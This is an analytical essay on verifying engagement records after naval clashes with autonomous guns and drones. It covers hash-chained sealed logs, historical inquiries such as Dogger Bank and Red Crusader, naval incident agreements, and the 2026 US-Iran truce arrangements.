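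The crew could alter log entries until the ship next sends a hash of the log. If it sent one every ten minutes, a whole encounter could fall between two hashes, leaving the crew several minutes to rewrite the record. Sending a hash after every shot would shorten that time, but a transmission can reveal the ship's position, so a captain expecting a second missile might sensibly choose not to transmit. An enemy may also be jamming the link.

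The simple chain has another drawback. To check entry 2 against the final hash, an investigator would have to read entry 3 as well, and every later entry in a longer log. The recorder can avoid this by first making a separate code for each record:

c(i) = H(s(i) ‖ r(i))

Here s(i) is a long random number, and the chain uses c(i) in place of r(i). To disclose only the jamming entry, the navy hands over that entry's text and random number, together with h(1) and c(3). The investigator computes c(2), then h(2), then h(3), and compares the result with the deposited hash. If the two match, the entry is genuine, and the investigator has not seen the contents of the other two entries. A gun has only a few modes, so without the random number an outsider could hash each possible entry and see which one matched.

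For long logs, Bindschaedler and colleagues add a Merkle tree. The recorder hashes the entries' codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code covers the whole batch. Checking one entry out of 1,000 then takes about ten other codes instead of hundreds. They also encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor can open three entries out of 1,000 without opening the rest.

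In tests on records from software agents, a system that hashes each log entry detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added about 0.048 milliseconds and 512 bytes per entry. A Phalanx fires a round roughly every 13 milliseconds, so the hashing should not slow the gun down, although nobody has published such a test on a ship's gun.

Selective disclosure also lets a government, for example, disclose the firing signal but withhold the jamming. If the entries have consecutive numbers, an investigator who receives only the first and third can at least see that the second is missing and ask for it.

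### Sealed records of each use of force

The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed something similar for weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. To make a ban on autonomous weapons enforceable, they suggested checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it, because a weapon's owner could change its software after an inspection.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes identifying the operator and commander.
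2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of that record and the time of the engagement command.
3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot, stores its time and a hash of the weapon's data, and receives the control station's code over the normal communications link.
4. The state keeps the records, and inspectors collect only the hashes.
5. If someone questions the attack, the state discloses the relevant parts of the record, and the inspectors check them against the hash.

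For a command to have caused the shot, its recorded time at the control station must be earlier than the shot's recorded time on the weapon. If the usual account is right, recorders in both places would have shown a launch with no engagement command before it when a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003. That record would have made it harder to mistake the order to get ready for an order to fire.

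Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that the method would cost little because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. States could hand over the original data months later, when it no longer affected the fighting. He also thinks states could adopt sealed records voluntarily before any treaty existed.

The proposal would need changes for the destroyer. Gubrud and Altmann would permit automatic defences that protect people from threats too fast for a human response, and Altmann says researchers still need to work out how to include them. A gun in automatic mode receives no engagement command, so the glass box would have nothing to stamp. The proposal's main record covers the moments just before the shot, so it would miss the captain's decision at noon and perhaps the jamming. A better design would seal a record of every change to the mode or criteria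 when it happened, and a record of the whole encounter once the gun fired.

They also want permitted systems to wait for a human decision until safety requires an automatic shot. A log could show whether the destroyer's gun had waited. The crew could fairly argue that it had no time to wait, with six drones arriving together and about four seconds to deal with each.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also suggests that armed forces register each autonomous system with the version of its model, and tie the weapon's legal review to that version. The next check would reveal any later change to the model. This would help an investigator rerun the right model, but the paper leaves lethal weapons to later work.

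*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a secure chip inside a drone might also confirm how its owner had configured it, but calls the idea speculative. It would be difficult to ensure that nobody swaps the chip when a conflict begins. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a state could stop such verification at any moment. A sealed log has an advantage here, because a state that stopped cooperating after a clash could not take back the hashes it had already deposited.

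### False entries, missing entries and lost recorders

A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the ship sealed it, but the record may have been false when it was sealed. If someone feeds false echoes into the destroyer's radar, the recorder will seal a record of an attack that never happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system can't guarantee the truth of entries written after an intruder has taken control of the computer. A navy could also falsify its own records by building a recorder that wrote "warning sent" whether or not the ship had sent one.

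Their system does not guarantee a complete log either. It protects the entries it receives, but an event that never reaches the recorder does not break the hash chain. If the crew disconnected the jammer from the recorder before the encounter, the log would contain no jamming entry and every hash would still match. Regular entries confirming that each device was connected would make the disconnection harder to hide. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that AI agents cannot tamper with. The same principle suggests that neither the combat system nor its crew should control the recorder.

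Some logged events can be checked against outside evidence. Other ships may have recorded the warnings, and the drones' operators would have noticed when the jamming cut their link. The number of rounds left in the gun should be consistent with the number logged as fired. Faking all of this evidence consistently would be much harder than editing a file. But a private conversation between the captain and the watch officer may leave no trace unless a microphone picked it up.

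A recorder may also fail or sink, and the last entries before a missile hits are the most likely to be lost. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies software that saves each decision record durably before confirming it, which reduces the number of entries a sudden power cut can erase. IMO's *Amendments to the Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2021) requires a merchant ship's floating capsule to send out signals for at least a week so that searchers can find it. A navy might not want to reveal the capsule's location to a nearby enemy, even if the records were encrypted. If the capsule is lost, nobody can reconstruct its records from the deposited hashes.

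Even a complete and accurate ship's log covers only one side. To find out why three of the drones turned, an investigator would also need sufficiently detailed records from the drones. *Intelligent Forensics in Next-Generation Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a tamper-proof position log for drones, tested on 100 simulated flights with a baseline of one position every 15 seconds. At 60 metres per second, a drone covers 900 metres between those positions, so the log might show that it had turned but not exactly when. The drones' fallback settings would be more useful, and the operators could have sealed a copy ashore before launch, where the ship's gun could not destroy it.

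## Who could check the records, and would states let them?

The destroyer's government might show the ship's sealed log to a neutral expert, even if it would never give the log to the navy whose drones the ship shot down. States have occasionally let outsiders investigate shooting at sea, and two of those inquiries helped settle the dispute.

### The Dogger Bank inquiry

Early on 22 October 1904, a Russian fleet sailing to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea for ten to twelve minutes, killing two men, wounding six and sinking a boat. The Russians said they had seen torpedo boats. According to *The Dogger Bank Case*, a summary by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administers disputes between states, France suggested an international inquiry to stop the incident from having serious results. Britain and Russia agreed.

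The *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1904), signed on 25 November, set the terms of the inquiry. Britain, Russia, France and the United States would each supply a senior naval officer, and those four would choose a fifth. They chose an Austrian. The commission was to report on who was responsible and how much blame they deserved. It decided by majority, so neither side had a veto. Both governments promised to supply evidence "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", which left each free to decide what to hold back.

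The US State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905) reproduces the commissioners' report. A Russian transport ship, the Kamchatka, had fallen behind with engine trouble. It fired on a Swedish vessel and others, then radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". Admiral Rojdestvensky, who commanded the fleet, calculated that the torpedo boats could reach him at about 1 a.m. His standing orders allowed the officer of the watch to fire on an evident and imminent attack. At about that time, the fishing fleet sent up a green rocket to signal which way to trawl. Lookouts then thought they saw a torpedo boat about 3.5 km away, and the admiral gave the order to fire.

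| Question | The commission's answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trawlers commit a hostile act? | No | Unanimous |
| Were there torpedo boats nearby? | No | Majority, with the Russian member dissenting |
| Was it justifiable to open fire? | No | Majority, with the Russian member dissenting |
| Were the standing orders excessive? | No | Majority |
| What exactly did the ships fire at? | The evidence was not precise enough to tell | Majority |

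The most useful physical evidence came from the Russian cruiser Aurora, which several shells had hit. The commissioners thought the fleet might have aimed its first shots at the Aurora, which seemed to show no light when seen from astern.

The majority of the commissioners concluded that the firing was unjustifiable because there were no torpedo boats, without asking whether the mistake was reasonable. This makes the case a somewhat better precedent for strict liability than the word "unjustifiable" alone would suggest. But they also thought the admiral had every reason to find his situation alarming. They noted that another Russian admiral had passed the trawlers a little earlier, lit them with a searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on, which looks like good evidence that the mistake was avoidable.

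Russia accepted the findings and paid about $300,000. It was already losing ships and men to Japan and had little to gain from a second war. The commissioners also made acceptance easier by adding that their findings did not discredit the admiral's military qualities or humanity.

### The Red Crusader inquiry

On 29 May 1961 the Niels Ebbesen, a Danish fisheries inspection ship, arrested the Scottish trawler Red Crusader off the Faroe Islands. The trawler's skipper denied that he had been fishing inside the agreed limit. He followed the Danish ship towards port for a few hours with two Danish crewmen aboard the trawler, then locked them up and tried to escape. The Danish captain opened fire.

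The British and Danish governments set up a commission through an exchange of letters, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Exchange of Notes* (1961). Its members were two professors and a captain, none of them from either country. Their task was to establish the facts, and the terms did not mention blame. They held their hearings in private, and each government could question the other's witnesses. Nobody has ever questioned the other side's witnesses about the Vincennes's fight with the gunboats. Britain and Denmark agreed beforehand to accept the findings as final, and to publish the proceedings only if both consented.

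Radar distances and bearings put the trawler inside the limit from 21:00 to 21:14, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident*. The commission found no proof of fishing, but the crew had not stowed the gear, which was also an offence there. It found that the Danish captain had meant his first shots as warnings, and had then used a loud-hailer to call on the trawler to stop before he fired to hit. It concluded that neither the escape nor the locking up of his men justified such violence, and that he should have tried other means. In a question in Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament, an MP named the two specific faults as firing solid shot without warning and endangering lives on the trawler.

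Each side therefore won something. Six days after both governments published the report, a minister confirmed in Hansard (1962) that Britain accepted the findings as final. The two governments later waived all claims and charges against each other, according to Hansard's *Scottish trawler Red Crusader incident*.

The states risked fairly little by consenting in both cases. Denmark and Britain were allies arguing over a damaged trawler, and a fisheries ship's radar bearings revealed few secrets. The Dogger Bank commissioners relied mostly on witnesses. Neither commission had to ask a navy for its software, its firing criteria or the range at which its best radar can detect a missile.

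### What existing naval agreements require

Several agreements try to prevent clashes between navies, but they do much less to establish what happened afterwards.

| Agreement | Must the parties exchange evidence? | Does it cover uncrewed craft? |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | They must exchange "appropriate information" about collisions and other incidents | No, it defines ships as having crews and aircraft as manned |
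| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | No | It has no specific rules for them |
| US-China maritime talks, from 1998, and rules of behaviour, from 2014 | Officers can raise incidents, but neither side has to hand over its recordings | They have no specific rules for them |

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement bans simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's passing ships. Under the agreement, the two navies exchange "appropriate" information about incidents through their naval attachés and meet every year to review them. Each navy chooses what information is appropriate to send, and no neutral person decides who was right. The meetings may still have helped because they were private, so an officer could admit a mistake without doing so in front of the press.

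Pacific navies adopted the voluntary 2014 code at a meeting in Qingdao, China. It advises commanders not to aim fire-control radar at ships or aircraft they meet, which is what Japan later accused South Korea and China of doing. Those disputes might have been easier to settle if the code had also required navies to keep recordings of their radar use.

China cancelled the US-China talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An investigation that depended on those meetings would have stopped for well over a year for reasons unrelated to the incident.

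Drone designers could attend the annual meetings. If American and Chinese officers found that jamming made one side's drones turn towards ships, one software update could change the fallback route on every drone of that type, which is much easier than changing the habits of hundreds of captains. This is a good reason to extend the older agreements to uncrewed craft, even if navies never exchange full logs.

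### Four ways to check a log

A navy could release its own logs when it chose, deposit their hashes with someone else, open them to a joint examination after an incident, or accept permanent inspectors.

| Design | What the navy reveals | Main cost | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs released by choice | Whatever it selects | Very little | Not much, unless outside evidence supports the log |
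| Deposited hashes | That a record exists, and roughly when the ship sealed it | Radio transmissions from the ship | That nobody has altered a log released later |
| Joint examination | Agreed parts of the log, to a few people | Months of expert work and some secrets | The order of events, the settings and perhaps the causes |
| Standing inspectorate | How its recorders work, in peacetime too | Permanent staff and regular access to warships | Whether the recorders are complete, as well as what a joint examination can show |

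Governments already release logs voluntarily, usually with poor results. The destroyer's government, for example, could publish a true recording of its radio warnings and leave out the jamming that stopped the drones from obeying them.

Hashes need very little storage. If a thousand ships each sent a 32-byte hash every minute, they would produce about 46 megabytes a day. The navy could publish the hashes openly, so it would not need to trust the depositary with a secret. If a ship sent a hash only after firing, the timing would reveal the shot, so ships should send hashes on a fixed schedule whenever the captain can safely transmit. The navy could deposit hashes of the ship's software and normal firing criteria ashore before it sailed.

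A joint examination would help more in the drone case, because the ship has the jammer's start time and the drones' operators have the fallback settings. If one side opened its records first, the other could adjust its story to fit, so both should deposit hashes of their records before either opens them. The examiners could then use both sets of records to answer agreed questions: when the jamming began, when the drones turned, what their software was set to do on losing contact, and when the gun fired.

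A standing inspectorate could check the recorders before any clash, including whether anyone had disconnected the jammer from the log. If 5% of the recorders in a large fleet had such a gap, inspecting 20 ships at random would give a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). But a major navy is very unlikely to give foreign inspectors free access to its combat systems. It might accept inspectors who examined only the recorder, much as Gubrud and Altmann proposed with their glass box, but those inspectors would still have to confirm that the recorder received data from every weapon.

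The most realistic arrangement is probably for both governments to deposit hashes of their logs routinely and agree in advance to examine the logs jointly if someone is killed. Hashes alone would let both governments withhold their logs, but would make it harder to deny that the logs exist.

### When silence counts against a navy

A government that refuses to release a ship's log may look guilty if everyone knows the log exists. Economists make a similar argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods. The seller with the best goods proves their quality, so buyers think less of every seller who stays silent. The best of the remaining sellers then has a reason to do the same, and this continues until only the worst are silent. Likewise, a navy would publish a log that cleared it, so outsiders could suspect that a withheld log was incriminating.

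The argument depends on disclosure being cheap. A navy whose log clears it completely may still refuse, because the same log shows how far away its radar first detected the drones. Let g be the chance, before anyone hears from the navy, that its log would show it at fault, and s the chance that an innocent navy stays silent to protect its secrets. If a navy at fault always stays silent, then

P(at fault, given silence) = g / (g + (1 − g) × s)

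Suppose g is 50%.

| How often an innocent navy would stay silent | Chance that a silent navy is at fault |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 20% of the time | 83% |
| 80% of the time | 56% |

In the last row, silence changes the estimate by only six percentage points, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it. The situation for warships today is probably similar. South Korea may have refused Japan's proposal to compare radar data because it had something to hide about the incident, or only because it wanted to protect secrets about the radar. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice was similarly cautious about drawing conclusions from Britain's refusal to produce its naval orders.

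If navies had a safer way to disclose their records, refusing to do so would be stronger evidence of fault. An innocent navy would have less reason to refuse if it could show three log entries in private to examiners it had helped to choose. If innocent navies then refused in 20% of cases instead of 80%, the chance that a navy that refused was at fault would rise from 56% to 83%. This may be the best argument for joint examination, since it could help even when one side declines.

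Holding a navy's silence against it could also backfire, because a navy that expected this might decide to record little. Governments would therefore have to agree on a minimum set of records before an incident and treat a missing recorder as a refusal to share them. Silence is also weak evidence if both sides keep it, as the United States and Iran largely did over their clashes near Hormuz. Either side would put more pressure on the other by offering to open its log if the other did the same than by demanding to see the other's log.

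The model oversimplifies why navies publish their logs. A navy at fault might publish because its log showed an honest mistake, and some logs would help both sides. A judge shouldn't treat a refusal to publish as an admission of fault.

### A proposed agreement and the UN talks

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and focused on military systems in the air and at sea. They hoped it would reduce accidental escalation and clarify how far a machine's behaviour reflected human intentions. That would help with the six drones, whose turn towards the ship might have been a planned attack or the result of a lost link.

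Horowitz and Scharre's proposal has influenced thinking more than diplomacy, and no two rival navies have announced an agreement of the kind they wanted. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of states endorsed, but China and Russia did not. The declaration calls for testing and auditable methods, but it is voluntary and has no procedure for investigating a clash.

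To settle disputes about a first shot, such an agreement would have to go further than its 1972 model by specifying which records each side must preserve, how soon the two sides must exchange the basic times, and who would examine the rest. It should also cover company-owned craft, since a boat like the one Seasats sent near a Chinese warship could start the same kind of dispute.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons cover more states but deal less directly with incidents. The expert group's draft of December 2025 relies on each state to investigate its own incidents. An investigation could help a navy fix its own gun, but the other side would not necessarily see the result.

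Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

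The drafters could add a duty to keep engagement logs without first agreeing on which weapons to ban. Even states that want to keep automatic guns have some interest in proving why one fired. But these talks work by consensus, so a single government could remove the clause. The drafters would probably do better to first require states to keep the logs and leave access to separate agreements between navies.

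### What the 2026 truce provided

The June 2026 truce between the United States and Iran provided for monitoring, but its published terms contained no procedure for investigating a shot. In the text reproduced in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), both sides undertook not to "initiate any war or any military operation against each other", but they did not define "initiate". Paragraph 12 provided for an "executive mechanism" to monitor implementation, without specifying who would run it, what evidence it could demand or what would follow if it found a violation. A senior American official called the memorandum a "gentleman's agreement" and doubted the value of such an agreement with Iran, according to ABC News' *Key takeaways from the 14-point memorandum of understanding between US, Iran* (2026).

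The first talks under the memorandum took place in Switzerland. The mediators, Qatar and Pakistan, jointly reported encouraging progress on 22 June (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement*, 2026). Sharjah24 (2026) reported that the parties had agreed to a "monitoring and dispute resolution group" and a communication line to avoid incidents. The line was meant to ensure safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Egypt Independent's *Mediators say Iran and US form communications line for Hormuz* (2026).

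The two sides described these arrangements differently. An Iranian negotiator mentioned a "contact point" for commercial ships in the strait and a "deconfliction cell" for Lebanon in The Express Tribune's *US, Iran form four working groups in Switzerland talks* (2026). Vice-President JD Vance said officers from the Revolutionary Guards and US Central Command would be based in Doha as a direct military channel, according to Arab Herald's *Iran, US set up communication line to avert military incidents in Hormuz*. But an Iranian security source called the line political, not military, in Press TV's *Iran-US communication line in Hormuz political, not military; transit rules unchanged* (2026).

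The difference mattered because two officers in the same building could have exchanged launch times within minutes and asked both forces to preserve their radar data, while a political contact would have had to ask the military for the information first. But even Vance's version was a way to avoid a clash, and the officers could have investigated one only if both governments had given them that job.

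The arrangement had little time to work. On 28 June each government accused the other of violating it, as RFE/RL's *Iran, US Trade Blame As Attacks Resume Despite Fragile Truce* reported. The Irish Times' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) pointed to vague wording and to critical issues negotiators had postponed, including Iran's nuclear programme. By 15 July the United States had reimposed its blockade because of Iranian attacks on ships, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships* (2026). Another truce followed, but Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither of the two main diplomatic efforts had produced a lasting agreement.

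A better inquiry could have removed one excuse for ending the June truce, but the truce might still have ended because the two governments also disagreed about the blockade, the strait and Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has also claimed that tankers were hitting sea mines despite American protection, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. A ship's engagement log would not show who laid a mine, so a monitoring group would have needed divers to recover fragments and serial numbers.

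### Secrecy, speed and bad faith

A log of the encounter with the six drones would reveal the radar's range, and an opponent could also learn from it how the ship jammed the drones and how close the next ones could come before the gun fired. The navy with the better equipment would usually lose more by sharing, which is one reason the United States might refuse to exchange records even on formally equal terms.

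Examiners can reduce the damage by asking narrow questions. They could confirm that the jamming began before the drones turned, without disclosing its frequency or power. Private hearings, as in 1961, would also help, and the navy could withhold some records until it had changed its settings. Some secrets would still leak, because even a "yes" can reveal what a sensor can detect. A navy would have to decide whether that was worse than having the world believe it had attacked first.

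Delay is a more serious problem. Britain and Russia took 34 days to agree on the Dogger Bank inquiry, and the commissioners reported about four months after the shooting. The Red Crusader report took almost ten months. More than half of that time passed before the commission existed, and a minister explained in Hansard (1961) that finding qualified people willing to serve had taken time. By contrast, President Johnson announced his retaliation for the supposed second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin late on the day the first reports of it reached Washington.

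Governments could save months by choosing the examiners in advance. They could also exchange a few facts within an hour of an incident, such as the time of the first shot and whether the gun was in automatic mode, and seal the remaining records for later examination. Such an exchange might have led Washington to pause in 1964, when the patrol's own commander was asking for a complete evaluation. It would help less in the middle of a war, because one more disputed shot may not affect what either side does.

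A slow inquiry can still calm a crisis because it gives leaders a reason to wait. In 1904 the British government, under pressure to respond, could say that a commission was investigating. But waiting also has risks. *The North Sea Outrage*, a newspaper account preserved by Papers Past, describes how a supposed forecast of the findings, unfair to Britain, enraged the British public. The writer thought the situation was almost as dangerous as in the first days after the shooting. Commissioners should therefore release agreed facts as they go, or make sure that nothing leaks.

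A government acting in bad faith could agree to an inquiry to gain time, supply false records, or reject the examiners' findings. Majority voting can keep its commissioner from blocking the report. In 1905 the Russian commissioner's dissent did not block the report, and Russia still paid. Deposited hashes would stop a government from rewriting a log after seeing the other side's evidence, and radar data from neighbouring states could expose a log that was false from the start.

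None of this would force a government that had planned the attack to take part. Governments would consent most readily before anyone had fired, when they didn't know whether they would be the accused or the accuser. Even then, a navy that knew its automatic guns were unreliable, or that meant to use drones to provoke other ships, would have a reason not to sign.
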